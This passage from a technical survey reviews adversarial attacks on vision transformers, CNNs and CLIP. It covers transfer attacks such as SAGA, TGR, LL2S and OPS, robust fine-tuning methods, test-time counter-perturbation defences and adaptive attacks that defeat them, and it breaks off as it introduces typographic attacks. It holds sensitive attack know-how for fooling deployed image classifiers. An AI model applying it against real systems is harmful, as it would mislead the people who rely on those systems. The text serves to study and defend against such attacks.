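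A further experiment on CIFAR-10 suggests that training matters as much as architecture. The attacker had a tenth of the training images, used the victim model, a ViT-L/16, to label them, and trained a surrogate on them. Attacks from a VGG-16 surrogate left the victim with 84.4% accuracy. Attacks from a ViT-B/32 trained from scratch were weaker still, leaving 92.4%. When the same ViT-B/32 was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, as the victim had been, its attacks reduced accuracy to 53.0%.

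### A ViT and a CNN as a joint defence

Mahmood and colleagues saw a possible defence in the low transfer rates. A system could choose at random between a ViT and a BiT model for each image. For ImageNet, they paired BiT-152x4 with the ViT-L/16 for 512×512 images. MI-FGSM fools this ViT every time, but the same images fool BiT-152x4 only 26.3% of the time. On average the attacker would succeed on (100 + 26.3)/2 = 63.15% of images, so the pair would keep about 37% robust accuracy, compared with 0% for the ViT alone.

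That calculation assumes that the attacker uses the gradients of only one model. The self-attention gradient attack (SAGA), which the same researchers designed to test the defence, uses both. At each step, the attacker moves the image in the direction of the sign of

G = α_C · ∇ₓL_C + α_V · φ ⊙ ∇ₓL_V

where C is the CNN, V is the ViT, and ⊙ multiplies two grids value by value. The numbers α_C and α_V set how much each model counts. The map φ estimates how strongly the ViT attends to each part of the image. To compute it, the attacker averages the attention weights over the heads of each layer, mixes them half and half with the identity matrix to account for the connection that carries each token past the attention step, multiplies the results across layers, and finally multiplies by the image itself.

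Attention weights and brightness values are never negative, so φ can't reverse the sign of the ViT's gradient. Where the two models' gradients disagree, φ makes the ViT's gradient more likely to outweigh the CNN's in regions that the ViT attends to, while the CNN's tends to outweigh the ViT's elsewhere.

The choice of α turned out to be critical. On CIFAR-10, with equal weights, the attack reduced the BiT model to 0.1% accuracy but left the ViT at 94.9%, presumably because the BiT model's gradients were much larger. With weights of 0.9998 for the ViT and 0.0002 for BiT, the ViT fell to 27.3% and BiT rose only to 24.7%, for an average of 26.0%. On ImageNet, weights of 0.99 and 0.01 brought the average down from 28.5% to 12.7%. (The main text of the study gives a success rate of 91.8% on ImageNet, slightly more than the 87.3% these figures imply.)

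SAGA also beat a basic attack that added the two gradients. That attack had neither the tuned weights nor the attention map, so the comparison doesn't show how much the map contributes.

Without the weights of both models, an attacker can't compute the gradients in the formula. Mahmood and colleagues tested the defence against two attackers in this position. One used RayS, which sends up to 10,000 queries per image and uses only the returned labels. Under RayS, the random pair's robust accuracy was higher than a single model's by 66.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 32.1 points on ImageNet. The other attacker had all of CIFAR-10's training images, labelled them by querying the defence, and fine-tuned a pretrained ViT-B/32 on those labels as a surrogate. Against this attacker, the pair kept 57% accuracy, 26.2 points more than a single model.

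The gain under RayS may come partly from the random choice of model rather than from low transfer. RayS searches for the point where the label changes, but a system that switches between models can return different labels for the same image. The other attacker used only one surrogate model. Neither test covers an attacker who applies the SAGA formula to one public ViT and one public CNN and submits the result.

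### Dropping the attention gradient

Other researchers tried to make attacks from a single ViT transfer better. Most started from Dong and colleagues' explanation for CNNs, that an attack overfits to peculiarities of its surrogate, and looked for parts of a transformer where this might happen.

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers*, suspected the attention weights. A small change in the image alters a self-attention head's output, A(x)V(x), through both the values V and the attention weights A. By the product rule, the output changes by

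A · dV + dA · V

The Pay No Attention attack leaves the forward pass unchanged but ignores the effect of changing attention weights when computing the gradient.

Ignoring the gradient through attention can reverse the direction of a step. Suppose that the attention weight A is 0.5 and the value V is 2, and that brightening one pixel raises V at a rate of 1 and lowers A at a rate of 0.4. The full gradient of the output A × V is 0.5 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.3, so an attacker trying to raise the output would darken the pixel. Pay No Attention keeps only 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and brightens it. This is the wrong step on the surrogate, but Wei and colleagues argue that it often works better on other models, because the way attention shifts is highly specific to each model, while the features the values carry are more widely shared.

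Attention-Fool, the patch attack of Lovisotto and colleagues, instead strengthens the attack on attention. The two approaches don't conflict, because Attention-Fool directly attacks a model the attacker has, so it can exploit weaknesses peculiar to that model. The large effect of dropping the attention term is more surprising, since Lovisotto and colleagues found that term about 20 times smaller than the value term. One possible reason is that the attack uses only the sign of the final gradient, so even small terms can determine the direction in which a pixel changes when the larger terms nearly cancel.

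Wei and colleagues combined Pay No Attention with PatchOut. At each step, PatchOut picks 130 of the 196 patches at random, applies the perturbation only there and updates only those patches, so the perturbation in one patch can't depend on a fixed combination of changes in all the others. They also added a loss term that rewards a larger overall perturbation within the budget. The table shows how often attacks generated on ViT-B/16 fooled other models when each change was made to the plain iterated attack.

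| Change to the iterated attack | Other transformers | CNNs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.97% | 10.63% |
| PatchOut | 34.92% | 12.55% |
| Reward for a larger perturbation | 37.79% | 16.55% |
| Pay No Attention | 42.47% | 18.75% |
| All three | 59.15% | 36.23% |

Pay No Attention helps most, but using more of the perturbation budget helps more than PatchOut does. This supports the suspicion, raised earlier about momentum, that some of the gains in transfer come from larger perturbations. Against CNNs, momentum alone succeeded 35.63% of the time, nearly as often as the three changes combined. Adding the three changes to momentum raised the success rate to 48.79%.

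Techniques designed for one family can weaken attacks on the other. TI, an attack that smooths the gradient to imitate averaging over shifted copies of the image, relies on CNNs treating all positions alike. When Wei and colleagues computed it on transformers, it did better than the plain iterated attack on all four ordinary CNNs they tested and worse on all eight transformers.

### Limiting extreme token gradients

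Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers with Token Gradient Regularization*, blamed a different kind of overfitting. During backpropagation, a few tokens can receive much larger gradients than the rest. These extreme gradients tend to reflect features that only the surrogate uses, and they can dominate the perturbation.

Their method, TGR, changes the gradients at three places in each layer: the attention map, the step that produces queries, keys and values, and the small network that processes each token. At each place, it sets the largest and smallest token gradients to zero and multiplies the rest by 0.25 or 0.75, depending on the place. In the attention map, it zeroes the entire row and column of each extreme entry. Zeroing one token at each extreme was enough, and the attacks transferred less well when TGR zeroed more than three.

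Zhang and colleagues measured the variance of the gradients in ViT-B/16 during an attack. With MI-FGSM, it rose from 7.5 in the deepest layers to 70.9 in the layers nearest the image, while with TGR it rose only from 1.7 to 6.6. However, multiplying gradients by 0.25 divides their variance by 16 regardless of which tokens are extreme, so part of the reduction with TGR is automatic and provides little evidence about overfitting.

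Adaptive token tuning (ATT), from Ming, Ren and colleagues, in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attack on Vision Transformer*, is a milder version. Its designers objected that the largest gradient may belong to an important feature, which TGR then discards completely. ATT instead multiplies it by

γ + λ(1 − √(Φₗ/Φₗ₊₁))

where Φₗ is the variance of the token gradients in layer l, γ is 0.5 and λ is 0.01. The part in brackets is meant to keep the variance from jumping between layers. With these settings it makes little difference. If the variance in one layer is four times that in the next, the factor is 0.49 instead of 0.5.

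ATT also cuts off the attention gradient in the deepest layers and weakens it in the shallower ones, whereas Pay No Attention cuts it off in every layer. The reasoning is that early layers use attention in fairly generic ways, while later layers depend on complex interactions specific to the model. A third component replaces PatchOut's random choice of patches with one that drops unimportant patches more often than important ones, and drops more of them as the attack proceeds.

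The next table shows the averages of the success rates that Ming and colleagues reported on four ordinary CNNs, without patch dropping. VMI-FGSM, the attack that corrects the gradient using neighbouring points, does not use the transformer's structure.

| Surrogate | MI-FGSM | VMI-FGSM | Pay No Attention | TGR | ATT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 29% | 41% | 39% | 43% | 50% |
| PiT-B | 32% | 44% | 55% | 68% | 75% |
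| CaiT-S/24 | 44% | 52% | 52% | 54% | 68% |
| Visformer-S | 41% | 52% | 52% | 62% | 77% |

On the plain ViT, the general-purpose VMI-FGSM beats Pay No Attention and nearly matches TGR. The methods designed for transformers do much better on PiT, which shrinks its token grid by pooling, as a CNN does, and on Visformer, which combines convolutions with attention. Against CNNs, changing the source model from ViT-B/16 to Visformer gains 27 points with ATT, more than changing the attack from MI-FGSM to ATT gains on ViT-B/16.

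Ming and colleagues acknowledge that no theory yet links lower gradient variance to better transfer. In their tests, smoother variance did not always help, which suggests variance is at best a rough guide to overfitting.

### Changing the forward pass

All of these methods change only the gradient. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement*, changed what the surrogate computes in the first place. They had found that randomly skipping a few attention blocks during an attack improves transfer, which suggested that some attention maps encourage overfitting. Skipping a block throws away all its information, so their method, FPR, scrambles the maps instead:

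A′ = softmax(A ⊙ M)

Each entry of M is a random number between 1 − d and 1 + d. For ViT-B, d is 25, so an attention weight may be multiplied by anything from −24 to 26. FPR does this in five of the model's twelve layers. The attack then has to work for many different attention patterns, which is like attacking a series of slightly different models. As a side effect, the random multipliers also weaken the attention gradient, which partly reproduces what Pay No Attention is designed to do. The gradient weakens because large multipliers push the weights towards 0 or 1, where the softmax is nearly flat.

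The other half of FPR applies momentum to tokens. At each step of the attack, the surrogate's token vectors reflect an unfinished perturbation, so Ren and colleagues mix them with a running total from earlier steps. For ViT-B, the new total is 0.8 times the current vectors plus 0.3 times the previous total. This steadies the features the attacker uses to compute the gradient.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) took varying the surrogate further in *Harnessing the Computation Redundancy in ViTs to Boost Adversarial Transferability*. A ViT has more heads, neurons and tokens than it needs for most images, so an attacker can disturb many of them without making the model useless. When the researchers set a random 40% of the attention scores to zero, attacks succeeded nearly as often on the surrogate and transferred better to other models. Setting more than 40% to zero made attacks less effective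 on both the surrogate and the other models.

Their method, LL2S, chooses from several such operations. It can zero attention scores, shuffle attention maps among the heads, add tokens from the clean image, or average several copies of the per-token network, each with a different random set of neurons switched off. A sampling table holds the probability of using each operation in each layer. During the attack, LL2S raises the probabilities of operations that lead to a higher loss. A perturbation that works under all these variations can't depend much on any one head or neuron.

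LL2S also adds tokens that don't represent any part of the image and trains them to make the surrogate resist attack, without changing its weights. With 400 added tokens, about twice the number of image tokens, the average success rate over eight models rose from 54.1% for plain MI-FGSM to 68.3%. Tokens trained once and reused for every image reached 69.8%. But with only ten reused tokens, the rate fell to 21.9%, so the method needs many tokens, which take extra time and memory.

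With ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, LL2S fooled ResNet-50 on 77.7% of images, compared with 39.4% for MI-FGSM. Liu and colleagues also ran PGN, the general-purpose attack that looks for flat maxima, and it reached 68.9%, well above TGR (53.4%) and FPR (52.3%). An attacker could therefore achieve much of what the transformer-specific methods did by ignoring the architecture and searching for flat regions of the loss.

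### The ViT surrogate in the 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues ran most of the attacks in their benchmark from a ResNet-50, but also tested these methods with a ViT surrogate, under the same conditions for each method. The table gives success rates on two CNNs and two other transformers.

| Attack from ViT | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | PiT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay No Attention with PatchOut | 47.3% | 69.3% | 55.8% | 64.2% |
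| TGR | 57.9% | 80.3% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| ATT | 61.1% | 79.7% | 68.3% | 81.6% |
| FPR | 56.6% | 83.6% | 54.6% | 71.0% |
| LL2S | 76.8% | 90.1% | 80.6% | 92.7% |

LL2S leads by a wide margin everywhere, and its rate on ResNet-50 is close to the one originally reported. FPR does less well than it did in Ren and colleagues' tests, where it beat earlier methods, including TGR, by an average of up to 7.0 points. Here it beats TGR by 0.4 points on average over all models and defences, and does worse than TGR on ResNet-50.

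Every attack in the table fooled VGG-16, a CNN, more often than PiT, a transformer. Some of that gap may reflect VGG-16's lower accuracy on clean images, if the benchmark counts images that a model misclassifies even without an attack. Still, the result suggests that the difference between CNNs and transformers is not the main obstacle to transferring these attacks, since one would then expect PiT to be fooled more often.

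### From a CNN to a ViT

Transferring attacks from CNNs to ViTs was harder from the start. In the same benchmark, MI-FGSM computed on ResNet-50 fooled the ViT on only 14.5% of images. An attack computed on ResNet-50, VGG-16 and two other CNNs at once reached 32.2%, and MBA, which samples many versions of its surrogates' weights, reached 53.7%.

Improving the gradients from a single CNN increased transfer more. Momentum integrated gradients (MIG) adapts a technique for explaining a model's predictions. It averages the gradient along a path from a baseline, such as a blank image, to the current image, and then accumulates the result with momentum. This average replaces the gradient at the current image and depends less on the slope at any one point. A later version, MuMoDIG, uses several baselines.

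Another group of attacks changes the image before each gradient computation, for example by resizing it or rotating blocks of it. The perturbation then has to work despite these changes, much as a model trained with augmentation has to recognise altered images. The next table shows both approaches, always with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

| Attack from ResNet-50 | How it computes the gradient | VGG-16 | Swin | ViT |
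|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | at the current image | 57.9% | 28.1% | 14.5% |
| MIG | along a path from a baseline | 69.0% | 44.3% | 24.8% |
| MuMoDIG | along paths from several baselines | 87.4% | 71.7% | 45.4% |
| DIM | after random resizing and padding | 71.0% | 45.3% | 27.5% |
| BSR | after shuffling and rotating blocks | 96.8% | 84.7% | 54.3% |
| L2T | after learned combinations of changes | 95.1% | 86.4% | 63.2% |
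| OPS | over random operators and random perturbations | 98.8% | 96.3% | 90.6% |

Operator-perturbation-based stochastic optimisation (OPS) applies random transformation operators, which make the surrogate behave like a collection of related models, and adds random perturbations to the current adversarial image. The attacker follows the gradient accumulated over many combinations of the two. An image whose loss stays high under all of them lies in a broad region of error and doesn't depend on precise alignment with ResNet-50's filters.

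OPS far outperformed the other attacks, fooling each of the eight standard models in the benchmark on at least 90% of images. Against DiffPure, a defence that uses an image generator to clean the input, it succeeded on 88.9% of images, while no other attack that transforms its input exceeded 46.5%. OPS needs more computation per step than MI-FGSM, but an attacker can do all of it offline, without querying the victim model.

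### What remains of the barrier

Mahmood and colleagues thought that CNNs and ViTs might have different boundaries between classes. To illustrate this, they moved an image along the gradient and along a random direction, and coloured each point by the class the model predicted. The maps looked very different for ViTs, BiT models and ResNets. However, they used only one image per dataset, and each map shows only two directions in a space of more than 150,000 dimensions. Wei and colleagues drew nearly the opposite conclusion from their own transfer results, suggesting that CNNs and ViTs learn more similar features than one might suspect.

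Results from the later attacks support Wei and colleagues' view, at least for untargeted attacks at 16/255. If OPS can find images that fool both CNNs and vision transformers using only a CNN, such images must be common, and the low transfer rates of 2021 were mostly due to how the attacks searched for them. The two families' decision boundaries may still differ in most other places. A budget of 16/255 also leaves a lot of room for shared errors, and smaller budgets are a harder test.

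This weakens the case for the random pair as a defence. If a system chose at random between VGG-16 and the ViT in the benchmark, OPS images made on ResNet-50, without access to either model, would fool it (98.8 + 90.6)/2 = 94.7% of the time. The original defence used BiT models, which the benchmark does not include. In 2021, attacks made on a ViT transferred less often to BiT-152x4 than to the other CNNs, so the original pair might be more resistant.

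Targeted attacks, which must produce one chosen wrong answer, still often fail to transfer. When Wang and colleagues allowed 300 steps to craft them on ResNet-50, OPS succeeded on only 13.0% of images on the ViT. It did little better on VGG-16 (19.7%), so the difference between architectures can't be the main reason for its low success rate. Of the nine attacks compared, L2T had the highest rate on the ViT, at 41.5%, but it reached 80.5% on VGG-16, 84.3% on Swin and 93.6% on Visformer. The remaining gap is therefore between the plain ViT and the other models, including transformers that process images more locally.

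## Direct attacks on CLIP and robust fine-tuning

CLIP works like any other classifier once a user has written a sentence for each label. OpenAI published the weights of its CLIP models, so an attacker can compute gradients and run PGD on them directly. Without special training, CLIP has almost no resistance to these attacks, even when each pixel value may change by only 1/255 of its range.

### Attacking with and without labels

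The usual attack raises the loss for the correct label, computed from cosine similarities:

L = −log( exp(100 · cos(f(x + δ), t_y)) / Σₖ exp(100 · cos(f(x + δ), tₖ)) )

Here f is the image encoder, tₖ is the text vector of label k, y is the correct label and 100 is CLIP's scale factor. The text vectors stay fixed, so the attacker only needs the gradient through the image encoder.

Suppose a photograph of a cat has a cosine similarity of 0.28 with the text for "cat" and 0.25 with the text for "dog". CLIP scales these to 28 and 25, which gives "cat" a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻³), or about 95%. If an attacker closes the gap of 0.03, the two labels become equally likely, and any further change in the same direction makes the answer "dog". If the two text vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with each other, the image vector has to turn by less than 3 degrees to close the gap. The image-text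 similarities in this example are realistic. Cui, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *AGFT*, measured an average of 0.29 for CLIP's best label and 0.22 across all labels.

An attacker who doesn't know which labels the user will choose can instead push the image vector as far as possible from where it started, by maximising

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂

This attack has to start from a random perturbation. At δ = 0 the distance is zero, its minimum, so the gradient gives no direction for the first step.

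In *ATAC*, Su and Balogh (2025) tested both attacks on CLIP's ViT-B/32 encoder, using ten steps at 4/255 on six datasets. CLIP's accuracy was 0.03% under the attack that used the correct label and 10.04% under the label-free attack. The label-free attack was least effective on datasets with only ten labels, where accuracy was 25.1% on STL-10 and 17.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.5% on a set of 102 flower species. With few labels, the image vector can probably move far before a wrong label becomes the closest.

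More steps seem to make up for the missing label. *Backdoor as Probe* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran a label-free PGD attack on ViT-B/16 for 50 steps at the same budget, which cut ImageNet accuracy from 63.9% to 0.1%.

### Undefended CLIP at one brightness step

In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked CLIP's ViT-B/32 with a perturbation budget of 1/255. Ten steps of PGD cut its accuracy, averaged over 14 datasets, from 62.03% to 3.06%, and AutoAttack cut it to 0.05%. Cui and colleagues ran 20 steps of PGD but measured a higher accuracy, 6.24%, on a slightly different set of 15 datasets. Their step size was 1/255, the whole budget, which leaves PGD little room for fine adjustments. The AutoAttack result suggests that most of the accuracy left after PGD at this budget is there because the attack is weak.

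Training on captions does not seem to have made the encoder more robust than training on labels. Cui and colleagues' attack reduced the accuracy of CLIP's ViT-B/32 on ImageNet to 1.1%. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found 9.5–17.2% for label-trained versions of ViT-B/32 at the same budget, but their attack took eight much smaller steps, so the two results are only roughly comparable.

Attacks reduce the accuracy of both CLIP's ResNets and its ViTs to nearly zero, so it is hard to say which are weaker. In *R-TPT*, Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025) measured 0.1% accuracy on ImageNet for the CLIP ResNet-50 after seven PGD steps at 1/255. Wang and colleagues measured 0.0% for ViT-B/16 after ten steps. Comparing the two architectures would require a smaller perturbation budget, like the fractions of a brightness step that Shao and colleagues used on ordinary classifiers.

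Some evaluations also use different attack settings for the two kinds of encoder. In *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, Kim and Um (2026) ran 100 PGD steps on CLIP's ViTs and only 10 on its ResNet, all at 4/255. They give no reason, but they may have followed earlier practice. Sheng and colleagues, whose defence they compare with their own, had used 100 steps at 4/255 for a ViT and 7 steps at 1/255 for a ResNet. The difference hardly matters for undefended CLIP, where no encoder scored above 0.1%, but it does matter once a defence is in place. With Kim and Um's defence, the ResNet-50 scored 34.8% and the ViTs 45.2–64.3%, and these figures mix the effect of the encoder with that of the attack.

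Averages can also hide errors. Sheng and colleagues report an average robust accuracy of 3.0% for the undefended ViT-B/16 over eight datasets. The model scores 0.0% on seven of them, so the whole average comes from the eighth, a dataset of aircraft types on which every method scores exactly the same with and without the attack.

### TeCoA and FARE

Training CLIP from scratch on attacked images would take a lot of compute, so most defences fine-tune the pretrained image encoder for a few epochs and leave the text encoder unchanged. The aim is zero-shot robustness, which is resistance to attacks on datasets and labels not used in fine-tuning.

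TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2023, was the first such method. It applies the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues to the CLIP loss given above:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

For each ImageNet photograph, the trainer computes a perturbation that makes CLIP less likely to match the image to the sentence for its correct label, then adjusts the encoder's weights so that the perturbed image matches that sentence again.

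FARE, from Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), needs no labels. It uses a frozen copy of the original encoder, f₀, as a reference:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖f_θ(x + δ) − f₀(x)‖₂² ]

The inner step is the label-free attack, and the outer step pulls the attacked image's vector back toward the original CLIP's vector for the clean image. The budget includes a perturbation of zero, so the loss also limits how far the vectors of clean images can drift. TeCoA has no such limit and can move an image's vector anywhere, provided the correct ImageNet label stays closest.

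The difference shows in clean accuracy. Xing and colleagues retrained both methods, as did Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models*. Both groups used a perturbation budget of 1/255 to fine-tune ViT-B/32 on ImageNet and to test it.

| Model | Clean, Xing and colleagues | AutoAttack, Xing and colleagues | Clean, Dong and colleagues | AutoAttack, Dong and colleagues |
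|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 62.03% | 0.05% | 64.90% | – |
| TeCoA | 51.35% | 32.17% | 52.62% | 37.62% |
| FARE | 59.45% | 20.97% | 59.67% | 37.18% |

TeCoA lowers clean accuracy by 11–12 points, while FARE lowers it by 3–5. FARE is 11 points less robust than TeCoA in one study but about equally robust in the other.

The small differences between the two studies' datasets don't explain the disagreement. Under PGD, the two TeCoA models scored almost the same on Caltech101, a set of everyday objects (69.0% and 69.2%), but very differently on CIFAR-10 (37.5% and 60.1%). CIFAR-10 images are 32×32 pixels and have to be enlarged for CLIP, so the result may depend on whether the attack comes before or after the enlargement. The two FARE models' scores differed on nearly every dataset, which suggests that their training differed too.

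TeCoA also affects clean accuracy very unevenly across datasets. In Cui and colleagues' version, accuracy fell from 83.6% to 56.2% on food photographs and from 45.4% to 27.2% on satellite images, but rose from 59.5% to 63.5% on ImageNet. The encoder got better at classifying images with the labels it was trained on, but lost some of what it had learned from captions.

### Fine-tuning methods of 2026

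The newer methods are meant to keep TeCoA's robustness without this loss. AdvFLYP, by Xing and colleagues, trains on a million captioned web images instead of ImageNet and returns to the contrastive loss used in CLIP's original training. It perturbs the 256 images in each batch jointly, so that they match their own captions less well and other captions better. The encoder then learns to match the perturbed images with the right captions.

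Web captions often describe their images poorly, and attacks based on them can badly distort the image vectors. The full version of AdvFLYP therefore adds two penalties, one for changes in the image vectors and one for changes in the match probabilities. The first mainly protects clean accuracy, and the second mainly adds robustness. With both penalties, AdvFLYP averaged 38.39% robust accuracy at 1/255 over 14 datasets and three attacks: PGD, AutoAttack and Carlini–Wagner, which works on the gap between class scores. Its clean accuracy was 55.84%.

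AGFT, by Cui and colleagues, still trains on ImageNet but doesn't use the hard labels. TeCoA trains the encoder to give the correct label 100% probability, so "wolf" and "toaster" count as equally wrong for a picture of a husky. AGFT instead trains the new encoder to reproduce, on the attacked image, a softened version of the probabilities that the original CLIP gives the clean image.

AGFT softens the targets by computing them with a scale factor of 72, and it trains the encoder with a scale factor of 180. In the earlier example, cosines of 0.28 and 0.25 give a target of about 90% for "cat" instead of 95%, and the new encoder reaches 90% with a gap of only 0.012 between the cosines. In the measured similarities, the best label leads the average label by 0.075 in the original CLIP and by 0.029 after AGFT. The lead after AGFT is about 0.4 times the original, which fits the ratio of 72 to 180.

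Dong and colleagues found that models such as TeCoA poorly resisted attacks that used broader labels, for example "equine" instead of "horse". The resulting images often fooled the models on the ordinary labels too. Their hierarchical method therefore trains on several levels of a label tree at once. It places the vectors in a hyperbolic space, where distances grow rapidly towards the edge, with broad categories near the centre and specific ones further out. Each training perturbation is designed to raise the loss across the whole tree, with the most weight on the specific labels.

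The next table gives AutoAttack results at 1/255 for ViT-B/32. The last column shows how TeCoA did in the same study.

| Method | Datasets | Clean, before and after | AutoAttack | TeCoA under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvFLYP, full version | 14 | 62.03% → 55.84% | 37.74% | 32.17% |
| AGFT | 15 | 66.20% → 61.35% | 42.81% | 37.01% |
| Hierarchical | 15 | 64.90% → 62.14% | 42.72% | 37.62% |

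The three methods improve robustness over TeCoA by similar amounts (5.6, 5.8 and 5.1 points). AdvFLYP's raw score is 5 points lower than the other two, but TeCoA also scores about 5 points lower in that study, whose datasets include one on which CLIP's clean accuracy is only 15%. The hierarchical method loses the least clean accuracy.

Some of these gains are larger under PGD than under AutoAttack. AGFT scored 46.57% under 20-step PGD, 3.1 points ahead of the best earlier method in the comparison, but its lead under AutoAttack was 0.9 points.

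The discrepancy is much bigger for TGA-ZSR, an earlier method that adds a penalty based on the encoder's attention. Under PGD at 1/255, Xing and colleagues measured 37.93% accuracy and Cui and colleagues 40.84%. Under AutoAttack, Xing and colleagues measured 0.07% and Cui and colleagues 39.90%. A drop like the one Xing and colleagues found is typical of gradient masking, but a fault in either evaluation could also explain the difference.

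Robustness at 1/255 does not carry over well to larger perturbations. The full AdvFLYP model, trained at 1/255, had only 3.98% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. Training at 4/255 helps but lowers clean accuracy further. With that training, AGFT had 49.47% accuracy on clean images and 21.25% under AutoAttack, and the hierarchical method had 38.75% and 14.71%.

Fine-tuning also raises the models' robust accuracy far enough above zero to compare ResNets with ViTs, this time under the same attack. The RN50×4 in the first two rows is a scaled-up ResNet-50.

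| Method at 1/255 | ViT-B/32, clean | ViT-B/32, AutoAttack | ResNet, clean | ResNet, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA (RN50×4) | 56.93% | 37.01% | 52.04% | 28.88% |
| AGFT (RN50×4) | 61.35% | 42.81% | 51.23% | 30.56% |
| Hierarchical (ResNet-50) | 62.14% | 42.72% | 49.87% | 31.98% |

The ViT's robust accuracy is 8–12 points higher in each row. Some of that gap comes from its higher accuracy overall, but the ViT also keeps a larger share of its clean accuracy under attack (65–70%, compared with 55–64% for the ResNets). But both groups used ViT-B/32 as their standard model, so their training settings may suit it better. Bai and colleagues had shown how much such settings can matter for ordinary classifiers.

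### Counter-perturbations at test time

Other defences leave the encoder's weights alone and try to repair each image as it arrives. Test-time counterattack (TTC), from *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025), does this with the attacker's own method. The defender looks for a small perturbation that moves the image's vector as far as possible from its current position:

δ_ttc = argmax ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂

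This is the same label-free attack, except that x may already be an attacked image. The idea is that an attack leaves the image in a small "toxic" region around a wrong answer, and that almost any large move will take the image out of that region. To avoid damaging clean images, TTC first adds a little random noise and measures how far the vector moves. It counterattacks only if the vector moves unusually little.

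TTC's objective does not favour the correct class, and the defence weakens as the attack gets stronger. Su and Balogh found that TTC kept 24.6% accuracy on pictures of pets after ten PGD steps at 4/255. Kim and Um found 11.2% after 100 steps, and an average of 6.8% over their ten datasets.

Kim and Um's own defence, MAC, changes two things. It makes a second copy of the image, slightly rotated, shifted and rescaled and sometimes blurred or recoloured, and computes a counter-perturbation for both. It also replaces TTC's yes-or-no decision with a weight based on d, the distance the vector moves when the image undergoes another such change:

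w = σ((d − 0.7) / 0.01)

σ is the sigmoid function, which rises from 0 to 1. With d = 0.68, MAC applies about 12% of the counter-perturbation, and with d = 0.72 about 88%. It then averages the label scores of the two copies. Against the same 100-step attack, MAC averaged 45.2%, and its clean accuracy was 58.7%, almost the same as undefended CLIP's 58.9%.

Most of this gain depends on the rotating, shifting and rescaling. Without them, robust accuracy fell to 6.0%, about the same as TTC. Sheng and colleagues found something similar with R-TPT, which adjusts the label sentences for each image and combines the predictions for 64 altered copies. On the CLIP ResNet-50 at 1/255, averaging the copies' predictions alone raised robust accuracy from 2.4% to 41.3%, and the rest of the method added 4.5 points. These defences benefit from the fact that a perturbation computed for one exact image often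 stops working when the image moves slightly.

An attack can also reveal the correct answer. ATAC, a defence by Su and Balogh, flips and rotates the image, measures how each altered copy's vector differs from the original's, and corrects the image's vector along the average difference if the copies agree. A defence should not make attacked images easier to classify than clean ones, but ATAC averaged 80.94% over 13 datasets under PGD at 4/255, while CLIP gets 62.57% without any attack.

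Su and Balogh explain that PGD pushes the image vector directly away from the correct label, so the defence can infer that label from the direction of the push. On six of the datasets, ATAC's accuracy was 81.36% under ordinary PGD, 54.13% when the attack stopped at the first wrong answer, 37.51% under the label-free attack, and 35.44% under a targeted one.

### When the attacker knows about the defence

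In all these tests, the attacker computed the perturbation on plain CLIP without knowing that a defence would be applied. Sheng and colleagues argue that this is realistic, because an attacker can download CLIP but usually can't see what a company has built around it. But the results then depend on the defence's secrecy as well as its robustness. As Athalye and colleagues had shown for earlier defences, the real test is an adaptive attack, which takes the defence into account.

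Su and Balogh wrote two adaptive attacks against ATAC. One keeps the altered copies from agreeing, so the defence does nothing. The more damaging one makes them agree, which triggers the defence's correction, and chooses the perturbation so that the corrected vector is wrong. Against TTC, they used an attack that looks for images whose vectors a counter-perturbation can hardly move. Kim and Um attacked the complete MAC procedure, including its random changes to the image.

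Wang and colleagues' defence, Backdoor as Probe (BaP), edits one of the encoder's weight matrices so that attacked images produce a strong internal signal. It then moves any image that triggers the signal away from its current vector, as TTC does, and towards the patterns typical of clean images. The adaptive attack on BaP is designed to cause an error while keeping the signal low.

| Defence | Test | Ordinary PGD | Adaptive attack |
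|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | six datasets, 4/255 | 16.46% | 1.28% |
| ATAC | six datasets, 4/255 | 76.67% | 7.21% |
| MAC | ten datasets, 4/255 | 45.2% | 17.5% |
| BaP | ImageNet, 1/255 | 39.6% | 27.2% |

TTC and ATAC lose more than 90% of their robust accuracy, and MAC loses about 60%. BaP keeps the most, but it was tested at a quarter of the budget.

The last two figures are probably too high. Kim and Um's attack uses Athalye and colleagues' shortcut of computing gradients as if the defence had left the image unchanged, so its gradients are only a rough guide to beating the counter-perturbation. The attack on BaP takes only ten steps and does not account for the repair stage. That stage matters because removing the part that moves the image away from its current vector lowered BaP's robust accuracy under ordinary PGD from 52.3% to 22.3% over 16 datasets.

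MAC's robust accuracy of 17.5% is close to the 21.25% for AGFT trained and tested at 4/255, and MAC's clean accuracy is about 9 points higher, although the datasets differ. But AGFT's robust accuracy was measured using AutoAttack with exact gradients through the whole model, and MAC has not yet been tested against an equally strong attack.

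## Misleading CLIP with written words

The attacks on CLIP described so far need a computer to work out which pixels to change. Two months after OpenAI announced CLIP, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) showed in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* that handwriting can be enough. They put wrong labels on everyday objects, and CLIP often answered with the label instead of the object. They called this a typographic attack. In an example reported by The Decoder and other outlets, CLIP mistook an apple for an iPod because of a handwritten "iPod" note.

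### Neurons that respond to a thing and its name

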